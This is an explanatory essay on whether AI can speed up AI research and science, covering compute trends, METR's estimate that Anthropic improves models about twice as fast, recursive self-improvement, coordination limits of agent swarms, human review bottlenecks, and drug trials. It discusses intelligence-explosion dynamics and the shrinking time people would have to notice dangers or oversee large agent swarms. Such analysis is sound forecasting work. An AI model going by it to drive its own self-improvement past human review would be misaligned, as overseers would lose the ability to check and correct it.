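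Ord thinks a minimum like this is very likely. An AI agent can redesign its own scaffold in seconds, but better pretraining, the first and longest stage of training a language model, takes months. Replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades. Ord therefore expects an intelligence explosion to have several phases. Growth would start at the exponential rate that human researchers can sustain, speed up as AI took over more of the work, and settle into a much faster exponential once the generation time could not shrink any further. It would eventually level off as possible improvements ran out.

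A speed-up can move AI along the same curve faster, or it can change the curve's shape. If human researchers would have taken AI along a curve A(t), where t is time in years, then a tenfold speed-up gives A(10t). Suppose A would have doubled every year. With the speed-up, it doubles about every five weeks and grows roughly a thousandfold in a year, but the growth is still exponential because the doubling time stays at about five weeks. When the shape changes, the doubling time keeps getting shorter.

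A constant speed-up could still transform the world. As Ord points out, a tenfold speed-up would deliver a decade of progress every year and leave much less time to notice and respond to dangers. If researchers needed the same experiments as before, they would have to run ten years' worth in one year, which would take roughly ten times as many chips. Unlike most drug trials, many AI experiments can be shortened with more resources, in this case chips, but a training run still has steps that must happen in order.

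### How fast is computing power growing?

Genewein and colleagues of Google DeepMind estimate the growth of *effective compute*, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. They multiply three yearly factors:

- Computing power per dollar grows 1.5-fold.
- Spending on hardware grows 2.5-fold.
- Better algorithms do as much with a third of the computing power, which is worth a factor of 3.

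The product is 11.25, which they round down to 10. If the trend lasted a decade, effective compute would grow ten-billion-fold. Each factor is uncertain, and they note that higher estimates are common.

The third factor is a result of AI research, so we can't assume it when asking whether that research will slow down. The first two factors multiply to 3.75, while the computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year, or slightly faster, over the last decade. A company whose chips follow these trends can therefore run about as many frontier experiments each year as it could the year before. Its researchers can run many more experiments of any fixed size, so the speed-up depends heavily on whether they can learn from small ones.

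Leading AI companies have been able to add chips faster than the world as a whole because they still use a minority of the total. According to Epoch AI, they may take a much larger share within a few years. If they do, their growth would depend more on chip production. Worldwide spending on AI infrastructure is already approaching a trillion dollars a year, so production could speed up further only with dramatic changes to the economy.

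### More code and more finished tasks

Code is the easiest output to count. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its codebase in May 2026. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer there added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures quantity, not quality. METR researcher Kwa (2026) estimates that a researcher who produces eight times as much code achieves more than twice as much, provided the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some colleagues disagree with Kwa's assumptions.

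Researchers' own estimates are higher. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median answer was that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's newest model, as they would have without AI. The company expects the true figure was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks exactly what the question was and how long people spent answering it. In a review of an earlier Anthropic staff survey, METR (2026) objected to its small sample and framing, and noted that people find it hard to judge how much AI speeds them up.

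Finished tasks are better evidence than code, because a task counts only if the work succeeds. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended programming tasks at Anthropic reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, although another copy of Claude judged the results. In a standard test, a model tries to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast on average, and less than a year later Mythos Preview reached about 52 times as fast.

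This test has a fixed goal and a quick, reliable score, much like the wheel experiments. Choosing what to work on is harder to test. Anthropic's researchers selected 129 moments when a person had taken a research session in an unhelpful direction, and asked models what they would have done instead. Mythos Preview's suggestion was better than what the person had done 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. Because the sample included only poor choices by people, the test shows that models are improving but not that their judgement is better than a researcher's.

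At OpenAI, AI agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work by mid-August 2026. This figure measures running time, which can include hours when an agent achieves nothing. Agents' success rates rose between January and July, but people still had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The number of experiments per researcher was also at its highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. OpenAI attributes some of this increase to agents but notes that computing power also grew a lot over the same period, so the increase doesn't show that agents overcame a shortage of chips.

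### Is AI itself improving faster?

More code and more finished tasks speed up progress only if they lead to better AI. The most thorough attempt to measure this is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks.

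The estimate is based mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) explains that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways to analyse the data give results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other companies' models, the figure fell to 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the change, or its models are less specialised for such tests than its competitors' models, which would hide some of the change.

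Several people who follow the subject closely had expected a smaller speed-up. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had predicted only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Anthropic had said publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version of that statement gave a central estimate just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The uncertainty in all these figures is far larger than the difference between 1.97 and 2.

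Anthropic's safety policy gives special status to progress that is twice as fast as it was before AI contributed much, if AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company has already crossed this threshold. In early November, Anthropic told investors that it might cross it very soon.

A doubling on this index is also not a doubling on every scale. Ord points out that chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the usual rating scale but exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent. METR's result shows that scores on one widely used index are rising faster, but not how much faster AI is becoming useful for tasks without clear answers.

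### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

METR's rough guess is that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. One of those could be a new way of training models. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found that progress on its index had sped up by 90% in April 2024, around the time companies turned to reasoning models. AI was doing far less research then, so an acceleration of this size can happen without much help from AI.

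METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power that goes into training the models, does not explain the acceleration. That still leaves the computing power for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more chips. The argument uses a formula from Greenblatt:

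software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 · (computing power for experiments)^0.45

This is the case where σ is 1. Doubling both inputs doubles progress, but doubling only labour multiplies it by 2^0.55, an increase of about 46%, less than half of the full increase. Tadepalli concludes that AI's own share of the acceleration is below 50%.

METR and Tadepalli may disagree less than it appears from their percentages. If AI made the extra experiments worth running, it helped cause the whole increase, but the company still needed the extra chips to get all of it. On this account, a government that limited computing power for experiments would slow AI research considerably, even if it did not restrict the agents.

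In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't check this, because Anthropic removed its analysis of the bottlenecks from the public version, along with most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers.

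According to Globaia's summary, METR found that the speed-up comes mainly from AI assisting researchers, and that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training. If people still choose the experiments, their time could limit the speed-up before computing power does.

The measurements so far are compatible with every value of σ in the table. If Anthropic's researchers really were producing four times as much with no extra computing power for experiments, then with equal weights, research effort would rise 1.6-fold for a σ of 0.5, 2-fold for 1, and 2.25-fold for 2. METR would not be surprised by a speed-up from 1.3 to 3, which includes all of these. The results diverge widely only when thinking grows much further, so a company could double its pace and still be close to the limit. It could find out sooner whether it was by giving some teams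 more AI agents and others more chips for experiments, and comparing how much each group discovered.

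## Teams of AI agents: does communication limit the speed-up?

A company with enough chips to run a thousand AI researchers would still have to get them to work together. This gets harder as human organisations grow. People repeat each other's work, wait for each other, and spend more of the day in meetings. AI agents on a shared project face the same problems, although software may offer better ways around them.

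### Why a thousand workers do less than a thousand times the work

The number of possible conversations grows much faster than the team. A team of n workers has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so ten workers form 45 pairs and 1,000 form 499,500. If everyone reports to one coordinator, 1,000 workers need only 1,000 lines of communication, but the coordinator has to read 1,000 reports. Human organisations usually add layers of managers. If each manager can handle ten people, 1,000 workers need 100 managers, ten more above those and one at the top. Two people then have to summarise a worker's news before it reaches the top, and each may leave out something important.

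Some steps also have to wait for others. Suppose that a fraction s of a task must happen in sequence, and that N workers can divide the rest evenly. Compared with one worker, they finish faster by a factor of:

1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

If s, the share of the task that must happen in sequence, is a tenth, ten workers finish about 5.3 times as fast as one, and 1,000 workers about 9.9 times as fast. Adding workers can never make the task more than ten times faster, because the sequential part takes as long as before. In *Predictable Swarm Scaling*, Chai (2026) simulates tasks of this kind for a "swarm", a large team of AI agents. Each step becomes available only after certain earlier steps, and a coordinator starts another agent when one runs out of steps to do. If only three steps are available, a fourth agent has nothing to do.

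Duplicated work lowers the parallel exponent λ. With λ = 0.5, 1,000 copies of a researcher do about 32 (√1,000) times as much effective work as one.

The two formulas give very different results for very large teams. With λ = 0.5, a million copies work 1,000 times as fast as one, and adding more always helps. If a tenth of the task must happen in sequence, a million copies work less than ten times as fast as one. A value of λ measured on small teams could therefore be far too high for a huge team working on one problem. Such a value is a better guide to a population working on many problems, because a delay in one doesn't hold up the rest.

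A single mind running 1,000 times faster would avoid most of these losses, because it would have no colleagues to brief and would get through the sequential steps 1,000 times faster. In one eight-hour day it could do about four years of full-time thinking, though it would still have to wait for experiments. But a language model writes each word after the one before, so adding chips alone can't make one copy 1,000 times faster, and it is much easier for a company to run more copies.

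Toby Ord has estimated λ for teams of AI agents. According to Clark (2026), in the AI newsletter *Import AI 475*, Ord found that running ten times as many agents helps only as much as giving a single agent three to five times as many tokens. That puts λ between about 0.48 and 0.70, so 1,000 agents would count as between 27 and 125. In one comparison, a team of four needed about twice as many tokens in total as a single agent to perform equally well. Each member therefore used about half as many tokens as the single agent, so by working in parallel, the team could in theory finish in half the time. Ord had hoped for a lower λ, because that would have made an intelligence explosion less likely.

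### What digital minds can share

Genewein and colleagues list several advantages of digital minds that grow with computing power. Some of them could reduce the cost of working together:

- **Exact copying:** a thousand agents can start a job knowing everything that one of them has learned about it, while a new human colleague might need months to catch up.
- **Shared experience:** developers can store what one agent saw and did, and use the record to train others.
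- **Shared learning signals:** when a neural network learns from an example, training calculates a small change to each of its parameters. If identical copies work on different tasks, developers can average these changes and apply them to every copy, so each one learns from work it never did.
- **Fast exchange:** today's language models can take in several books in seconds.

An organisation of AI agents might need fewer layers of management. Genewein and colleagues suggest that an AI chief executive could more or less talk to every employee. They also say that watching another agent make decisions doesn't always provide enough information to learn how to make them. The record may leave out something that agent knew when it chose.

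The computer scientist Neil Lawrence argues that narrow communication has benefits. As Genewein and colleagues describe the argument, people can think far more than they can say. To predict and understand each other, they have to build detailed mental models and express what they know in general ideas. For example, a doctor can't give a student the memory of a thousand patients, so the doctor has to work out what those patients had in common. Machines that can send each other everything might never form such abstractions, or might form less general ones.

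This is a good reason to doubt that more bandwidth always helps. But today's models have learned from writing in which people already put their abstractions into words, and the models seem able to reason with those abstractions. Genewein and colleagues are unsure whether that is enough. A model also has to fit what it learns from an enormous amount of text into a limited number of parameters, which puts some pressure on it to find general patterns, no matter how fast it can communicate.

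Most agent teams make little use of these advantages. The agents' parameters usually stay fixed while they work, and they send each other written messages, much as people do. Their performance today may therefore understate what digital minds could gain from more direct ways of sharing information.

### Is a team better than one agent?

In 2025 researchers at Google and MIT tested whether it is better to give a fixed amount of computing to one agent or to divide it among several. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, used nine models from three companies and six sets of tasks. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

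- In independent teams, agents worked alone and a program joined their answers together.
- In centralised teams, a coordinator divided up the work and checked it.
- In decentralised teams, agents discussed the task with each other.
- Hybrid teams had a coordinator and some direct discussion.

The table shows how much each set of tasks gained or lost, as a percentage of the single agent's success rate:

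| Task | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +81% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | +6% | −11% |
| Technical tasks using typed commands | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the video game Minecraft | −39% | −70% |

In financial analysis, agents could look into different sources at the same time, and centralised teams raised the success rate from 35% to 63%. In Minecraft planning, however, each step depended on the last. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, put the stone in place and made the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check its materials and a third to make the wall. Only the third job was necessary, and the messages between the agents used computing power that the team could have used for the task.

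Kim and colleagues found that coordination added an overhead of 58% for independent teams and 515% for hybrid ones, relative to the work of a single agent. Teams also tended to do worse than a single agent on tasks where the single agent succeeded more than 45% of the time. This is only a rough rule, since decentralised teams still helped slightly on office tasks, where the single agent succeeded 63% of the time.

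The reported error amplification was 17.2-fold for independent teams and 4.4-fold for centralised teams. These figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures caused. The rate of failed tasks rose only about 1.1- to 1.3-fold. Independent teams were at a disadvantage because the program that joined their answers didn't compare the answers or let the agents vote.

Because the computing budget was fixed, the experiment measures how well a team uses computing power but gives little information about how soon it finishes. A company might accept a slightly lower success rate to get an answer in half the time. The most capable models in the study were from 2025, and newer ones may divide up work better.

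### Large projects

Cursor, which makes AI programming tools, has tested whether better organisation can reduce coordination overhead. In July 2026 its researchers had swarms of agents build SQLite, a widely used database program, from scratch. *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin, 2026) reports that a swarm with a newer coordination system produced work of similar quality to an older swarm's at a fraction of the cost. This is one company's test of its own methods, but it suggests that λ depends partly on how people organise the agents, and that they can raise it.

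Genewein and colleagues report that, in another large project, AI translated Bun, a program with about 500,000 lines of code, from one programming language to another in under two weeks. This work suits a team because agents can translate different files at the same time and the original program shows what each part should do. Designing a new program involves more decisions that the rest of the team has to wait for.

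A recent example from mathematics used far more agents. *It's the Agents, Stupid!* (Davenport, 2026) puts the OpenAI swarm behind the Navier–Stokes result at about 10,000 agents. The result took 88 hours. If all the agents worked throughout and λ was 0.5, the swarm was 100 times as fast as a single agent, which would have needed 8,800 hours, or about a year.

A single agent might also never have found the Navier–Stokes proof, and only a long run by a single agent could show whether it would have. Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, argues that more agents mainly bring speed. On harder problems, the gains from adding agents often shrink very quickly and may stop altogether. If that is right, a swarm can speed up a discovery that one agent would eventually have made, but it can't do much about a problem beyond every member. Making thousands of discoveries a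 year sooner would still speed up progress a great deal.

### Do agents build on each other's work?

*TerraLingua* (2026), a study from Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, looked for cumulative culture among AI agents in a simulated world. Twenty agents started on a 50-by-50 grid and had to find food to survive. They could send messages to their neighbours, share or steal energy, and have offspring. Each agent lived for at most 100 time steps, but it could leave written notes that others could read and change after its death. The researchers ran each version of the world five times.

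In one run, early notes recorded meetings between agents and proposals to cooperate. Later agents turned these into an agreement to share energy, and then into a master plan that used other agents' maps of where to find food. Agents also wrote political notes, first a series ordering everyone to report to a "command hub", then others declaring independence and calling for free collaboration.

To find out what the notes contributed, the researchers ran a version in which agents could write notes but not see them. These agents wrote an average of 3.3 notes each, compared with 5.3 in the standard version, and helped each other less. Yet their populations lasted an average of about 2,250 steps, compared with 1,670 in the standard version. The researchers think this was probably because the agents had less information to deal with. Letting agents remember 20 steps instead of one also shortened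 how long populations lasted, to about 755 steps. The agents used a fairly small language model, and a more capable one might have made better use of the extra information.

This shows that agents can extend each other's writing over many generations, but that falls short of cumulative culture. The language model had already learned from human text what agreements and manifestos look like, so a single agent could probably have written any of these notes without its predecessors. The notes also did not make the population better at surviving. In addition, the evidence for which notes had influenced which relied on another AI model's judgment.

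In *Discovering Adaptive Transmission Programs for Collective Innovation*, Colas, Perez and colleagues (2026) used a game with a clearer measure of progress. Ten simulated players started with water, fire, earth and air, and combined them to make new elements, such as steam from water and fire. The game has 720 elements in all. Each player tried one combination per step for 150 steps, and the group's score was the number of different elements it discovered. A sharing rule determined which past attempts each player learned about, up to 20 per step.

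In one study, a language model wrote sharing rules as short programs, then tested and revised them over 200 rounds. The winning rules from five such searches beat the best standard arrangement by 33% on average, and the top one beat it by 37%. The standard arrangements included fixed pairs, networks and a constant supply of randomly chosen attempts.

Colas and colleagues then took 100 of the best rules and changed only the content of the messages. Players heard from the same partners at the same times, but about attempts chosen at random. The average score fell from 88 elements to 67, about the same as for players who shared nothing. The number of messages players received had no clear relationship with how well the group did.

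Under the best rules, players received recent discoveries that they had the ingredients to use. Several rules prioritised elements that few players had, and one shared failed combinations that players might otherwise have tried. Some rules split the players into groups that specialised, then passed discoveries between the groups. This resembles the partial connections that helped human groups find treatments for an imaginary virus. But the evidence that separation mattered here is weak, because the group's diversity correlated with its score at only about 0.1.

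The advantage was 49% with 20 players and 17% with six, which suggests that choosing messages well matters more as a group grows. It was 16% when the players were language models. The rules also had access to everything that every player knew, which is feasible for software but not for a human organisation. Real research is also harder, because nobody knows in advance which results will be ingredients for something else. Still, the experiment is fairly strong evidence that a faster connection helps little if agents don't send each other the right information. That partly supports Lawrence, although the game had a built-in limit of 20 messages, so the experiment doesn't show how the players would have done without one.

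### When every member is the same

Human organisations gain from specialisation as well as from parallel work, but Genewein and colleagues note that specialisation in today's AI teams is often superficial. A developer may tell one copy of a model that it is a chemist and another that it is an engineer, but both have the same knowledge. Most of the gain in such teams therefore comes from working in parallel.

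Copies also tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose that N copies each estimate a quantity, and that the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ. The average of their estimates is only as accurate as the average of this many independent ones:

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

If ρ is 0.1, 1,000 copies are worth about ten independent estimators, and a million copies are worth no more than that.

The same problem affects checking. Three independent reviewers who each miss a certain kind of bug 10% of the time will all miss it only 0.1% of the time, but three copies that always miss the same bugs will all miss it 10% of the time. This is why it helped to check the Riemann proof with several independently written programs. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026), a mathematical study of when teams help, cites Kim and colleagues' finding that combining agents' answers carelessly can amplify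 shared errors, while more structured coordination can reduce them. Kim and colleagues also cite research in which debates between agents did not reliably beat simpler methods, such as asking one model the same question several times and taking the most common answer.

Companies can make their teams more varied by using models from different developers or by training copies on different experience. Genewein and colleagues imagine AI societies that train a specialist on many lifetimes of simulated experience and then copy it as many times as they need. But specialisation would weaken one advantage of being digital. Copies that are alike can share what they learn by averaging their learning signals, but an AI chemist and an AI engineer with different parameters would have to explain things to each other in words.

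### Can people keep up?

People still set the goals for most agent teams and decide whether to use the results. Kalzumeus Software's *Multiagent coding is the future* (2026) describes how this changes a programmer's work. The author used to run two or three agents at a time alongside other programming. With Grimm, a tool built by an investment fund, from two to more than 100 copies of Claude work on one machine and talk to each other, while the programmer gives instructions through a web page. The author thinks people can't really understand this way of working until they stop writing code themselves.

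Davenport believes that people can keep track of perhaps fewer than ten agents, and wants a ban on large swarms. Mollick had expected people to design the structure of agent teams as managers do, but concluded in *The Dot and the Swarm* (2026) that AI can learn to organise the work itself. People would then not have to assign tasks, but somebody would still have to check whether the finished work was good.

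Human review may then be the slowest step. AI translated half a million lines of code in under two weeks. If a programmer could carefully review 200 lines an hour, checking that much code would take 2,500 hours, or more than a year of full-time work. If human review originally took a tenth of a project's time and nobody could speed it up or divide it, then by the formula for sequential work, no number of agents could make the project more than ten times faster.

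Figures from OpenAI show that AI activity can increase much more than results do. Naam notes that OpenAI's researchers used 124 times as many tokens each but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. If only token use had changed, that would correspond to a λ of about 0.1. This isn't a fair estimate of λ, because many tokens go into work other than starting experiments, and the supply of chips also limits how many experiments a researcher can run. The figures also don't show how much of the gap comes from people having to read what the agents produce.

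People can avoid much of the reading when a computer can check the work, as with a Lean proof or a translated program that should behave exactly like the original. For other work, agents could select what people need to see, much as the best sharing rules did for the simulated players. An agent that showed a researcher only the three decisions most likely to be wrong would save a lot of time. But it would have to recognise its own weak points, and a second copy of the same model might overlook the same ones.

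## Drug development: do missing knowledge and slow experiments limit the speed-up?

A computer can check a proof, but finding out whether a new drug works requires giving it to patients and waiting. Researchers also don't yet understand the mechanisms of many diseases, so they lack much of the knowledge they need. Both problems could limit how much a digital reasoner speeds up drug development, however well it reasons.

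### From a target to an approved drug

Researchers usually start by choosing a *target*, such as a protein that seems to contribute to a disease. They look for a molecule that changes what the target does, then test it on cells and animals to see whether it helps and whether it is poisonous. If the results are good enough, they test it in people. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* gives these typical figures from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA):

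| Phase | What it tests | People | Time | Share of drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safety and dose | 20 to 100 | Several months | About 70% |
| 2 | Whether it seems to work | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | About 33% |
| 3 | Whether it beats the alternative | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | 25% to 30% |

After phase 3, the FDA reviews the evidence and decides whether to approve the drug. The whole process can take up to 15 years and cost $2.6 billion, according to Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*

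Multiplying the three pass rates, with 27.5% for the last, gives the chance that a drug entering phase 1 gets through phase 3:

0.70 × 0.33 × 0.275 ≈ 0.064

So about 15 out of 16 fail, and many of them fail after years of work.

### What would instant thinking save?

If a drug takes the full 15 years to develop and its trials run to the long end of the FDA's ranges, the trials last about seven years. That leaves eight for choosing the target, designing the molecule, laboratory and animal tests, gaps between trials, and the FDA's review. If half of those eight years were spent thinking and AI made that thinking instant, the drug would take 11 years instead of 15, so development would be about 36% faster. Even if all eight years were spent thinking and AI made all of it instant, development would be only slightly more than twice as fast.

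Saving time also doesn't produce more drugs if the number of trials stays the same. Patients would get each drug four years sooner, but the same number would arrive each year. Fewer failures would increase the number. This table assumes, for illustration, that 160 drugs enter phase 1 every year:

| Change | Phase 3 trials per year | Successful drugs per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37 | 10 |
| Instant thinking, same failure rates | 37 | 10, each four years sooner |
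| Phase 2 pass rate doubles | 74 | 20 |
| Phase 3 pass rate doubles | 37 | 20 |
| 80% pass every phase | 102 | 82 |

In the last case, better choices produce eight times as many drugs without making any trial shorter. But companies would have to run almost three times as many phase 3 trials, which are the largest and slowest, so they would need many more patients and hospitals. Whether AI can choose that well depends on how much anyone can learn about a drug before giving it to people.

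### Can thinking replace experiments?

The writer Kevin Kelly uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that intelligence can solve problems just by thinking about them. His essay *Thinkism*, published on The Technium, disputes a scenario in which a new AI works out how to design proteins within hours, orders some from laboratories by email, and has a working nanomachine two days later. Kelly argues that no intelligence could discover how the human body works by reading and contemplating all the existing research, because that research lacks the necessary data. Getting the data takes experiments on living things, which run at the speed of a cell's metabolism. A simulated cell could run faster, but researchers would have to test the simulation against real cells, which also takes time.

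Kelly accepts that AI would speed up science, and the disagreement is about how much. A good reasoner can choose better experiments and learn more from each one. Suppose that only one of 1,000 equally promising compounds kills a certain bacterium, and each test takes a month. Testing them one at a time would take about 500 tests on average, or 42 years. Someone who realises that they can mix half the remaining compounds and test them together will halve the possibilities each month and find the right one in ten months, because 2¹⁰ is slightly more than 1,000.

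That is a fiftyfold speed-up from reasoning alone. But if each test gives only a yes or a no, no reasoner can do much better than ten months, because it takes at least ten yes-or-no answers to distinguish 1,000 equally likely possibilities. To go faster, a reasoner would need evidence that some compounds were more promising than others, or a test that revealed more.

Existing data can sometimes provide that evidence. DeepMind's AlphaFold learned from protein shapes measured in laboratories to predict the shapes of other proteins, and researchers have used it to predict more than 200 million of them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that experiments would have needed about 80 years to produce what AlphaFold did in one. This clearly shows that analysing old data can produce new knowledge. But AlphaFold is a favourable case, because researchers had decades of measurements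 that all addressed the same kind of question. MacAskill and Moorhouse also note that AlphaFold doesn't provide everything researchers need to know about a protein to design a drug.

### From AI hypotheses to laboratory tests

Google's Co-Scientist is a system of AI agents that proposes research hypotheses. The agents search the literature, debate each other's hypotheses, rank them in a tournament and revise the best. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of the system's hypotheses in three areas of medicine.

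The first was acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. The researchers asked Co-Scientist for existing drugs that might treat it, and showed 30 of the top suggestions to cancer specialists, who helped pick five for testing. Three of the five slowed or killed leukaemia cells in a dish. Co-Scientist then proposed drugs that had no earlier laboratory evidence against this cancer. Experts chose three, and one of them, KIRA6, worked.

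Promising results in cells can leave it unclear whether a drug will help patients. One type of leukaemia cell was 18 times as sensitive to KIRA6 as the non-leukaemia cells used for comparison. But two other types were about five and ten times less sensitive than the comparison cells, so a dose strong enough to treat them might do more harm than good. Another of the successful drugs, binimetinib, worked at very low doses in most of the leukaemia cells, but it had already shown limited benefit in a phase 2 trial with patients who had been through many earlier treatments. Co-Scientist suggested giving it to newly diagnosed patients instead, which only another trial can test.

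In the second area, liver scarring, Co-Scientist proposed three types of drug. *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis* (2025) reports that two of them significantly reduced scarring in laboratory tests on small clusters of human liver tissue. One of the effective drugs already has FDA approval for a cancer.

The third was a puzzle about how pieces of DNA that carry antibiotic resistance spread between species of bacteria. In two days, Co-Scientist produced the explanation that a research group had found through experiments but not yet published. This is impressive, but the group knew which question to ask, and nobody would have known the answer was right without its experiments.

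A success rate of one in three or better is high for early drug research. But specialists chose which ideas to test, so the success isn't due to Co-Scientist alone, and a handful of drugs is too few for a reliable rate. Experts' opinions of the hypotheses were also less favourable than the laboratory results. They ranked Co-Scientist's answers to 11 research questions against those of three other AI models, from 1 for the best to 4 for the worst. Co-Scientist came first, but its average rank of 2.36 was only slightly better than the 2.5 expected from random ranking.

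Gottweis and colleagues write that they could not test their AI system's ideas in the laboratory on a large scale because doing so takes too much time and money. AI can therefore already produce hypotheses faster than people can test them. They also point out that the system has little access to failed experiments, because scientists seldom publish them, so an AI system may propose something that several laboratories have already tried without success. Publishing failures would be an inexpensive way to make both scientists and AI systems more productive.

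Automated laboratories could test more of these ideas. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect people to move into running experiments first, perhaps directed by AI, and robots to take over later. Robots can work all night and handle thousands of samples at once, but they can't make cells grow faster. If each round of an experiment takes two weeks and its results determine what to try next, a laboratory can complete 26 rounds a year, however many robots it has. More robots let it test more things in each round, which helps most when researchers can choose tests without waiting for earlier results.

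### AI-designed drugs in trials

By mid-November 2026, the FDA had not approved any drug discovered by AI. The closest to approval is zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis. In two phase 3 trials, around 70% of patients taking it had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with about 12% of those on a placebo. In June it also beat an approved drug of the same type (Chu, *Takeda’s zasocitinib bests Sotyktu in phase III psoriasis trial*). The FDA's decision is due in mid-March 2027 (pharmaphorum, *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1*, 2026).

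It isn't clear that zasocitinib counts as an AI discovery. Nimbus, the company that found it, used machine learning and physics-based simulations to assess more than 13,000 compounds, but the target was already known, and Nimbus's head of research doesn't call zasocitinib an AI drug. Nimbus identified the compound in 2020, and about seven years will have passed by the time the FDA decides. Faster thinking at the discovery stage would not have shortened that period.

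Rentosertib fits the label better, because Insilico Medicine used generative AI both to choose the target and to design the molecule. The drug is for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs. In a phase 2 trial with 71 patients, lung capacity rose by 98 millilitres over 12 weeks among those on the highest dose and fell by 20 millilitres among those on the placebo. This is encouraging, but the trial was small, and it was short for a disease that lasts years.

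Insilico Medicine (2026) announced in September that the first patient in its phase 3 trial of rentosertib had received the drug. About 320 patients will take either rentosertib or a placebo for a year, but the main results aren't due until October 2029, about three years after the trial began. The year of treatment is hard to shorten without learning less. The other two years come mostly from finding patients and starting them at different times. More hospitals and better recruitment could shorten that part, so biology doesn't set all of a trial's length.

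Some drugs identified with AI have failed. One from Verge Genomics, for the nerve disease ALS, never got past an early trial. Bilodeau reports that AI drugs have done better than others in phase 1 but may not keep that advantage in later phases. One possible reason is that phase 1 mostly tests whether the molecule is safe, which depends on how well it is designed, while phase 2 also tests whether its target matters in the disease. Researchers often can't tell from the existing literature whether the target matters, and if it doesn't, even a perfectly designed molecule will fail.

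### Amodei's forecast

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the influential forecast that once "powerful AI" arrived, biology would achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. By this he meant a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed.

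Amodei rejects thinkism too. He lists limits on what intelligence can achieve, including the speed of the outside world, missing data, and systems too chaotic to predict. But he argues that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of progress in biology, and that a larger number of talented researchers could make such discoveries ten times as often. One example is CRISPR, a method for editing genes. Scientists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial defence system it comes from, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. The delay suggests that they lacked an idea rather than data, although missed opportunities are easy to see in hindsight, and nobody can count the equally promising ideas that would have led nowhere.

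Trials are a harder problem for the forecast. Amodei argues that they are slow mainly because most new drugs barely work. By a standard formula, a trial with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect needs about this many patients in each group:

n ≈ 7.85 · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of patients who improve with the drug and with the placebo. If 70% improve with the drug and 12% with the placebo, as with zasocitinib, each group needs only eight patients. If only 17% improve with the drug and still 12% with the placebo, each group needs about 775. It could therefore take much less time to show that a more effective drug works.

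They would do less to speed up the search for side effects. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that affects one person in 1,000, researchers have to give the drug to about 3,000 people. Some harms also take years to appear. A better understanding of the body might let researchers predict more of these harms, but they would need evidence that the predictions were reliable before they could safely skip the trial.

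Amodei expects a drug to take about a year from start to finish, and notes that regulators approved the first COVID vaccines in nine months. Those trials could finish quickly partly because so many people were catching the disease. Lung scarring and ageing progress much more slowly, so trials of treatments for them would take longer. The length of a trial matters because researchers learn from one drug how to make the next. In ten years they could complete ten one-year cycles, but only one seven-year cycle like zasocitinib's.

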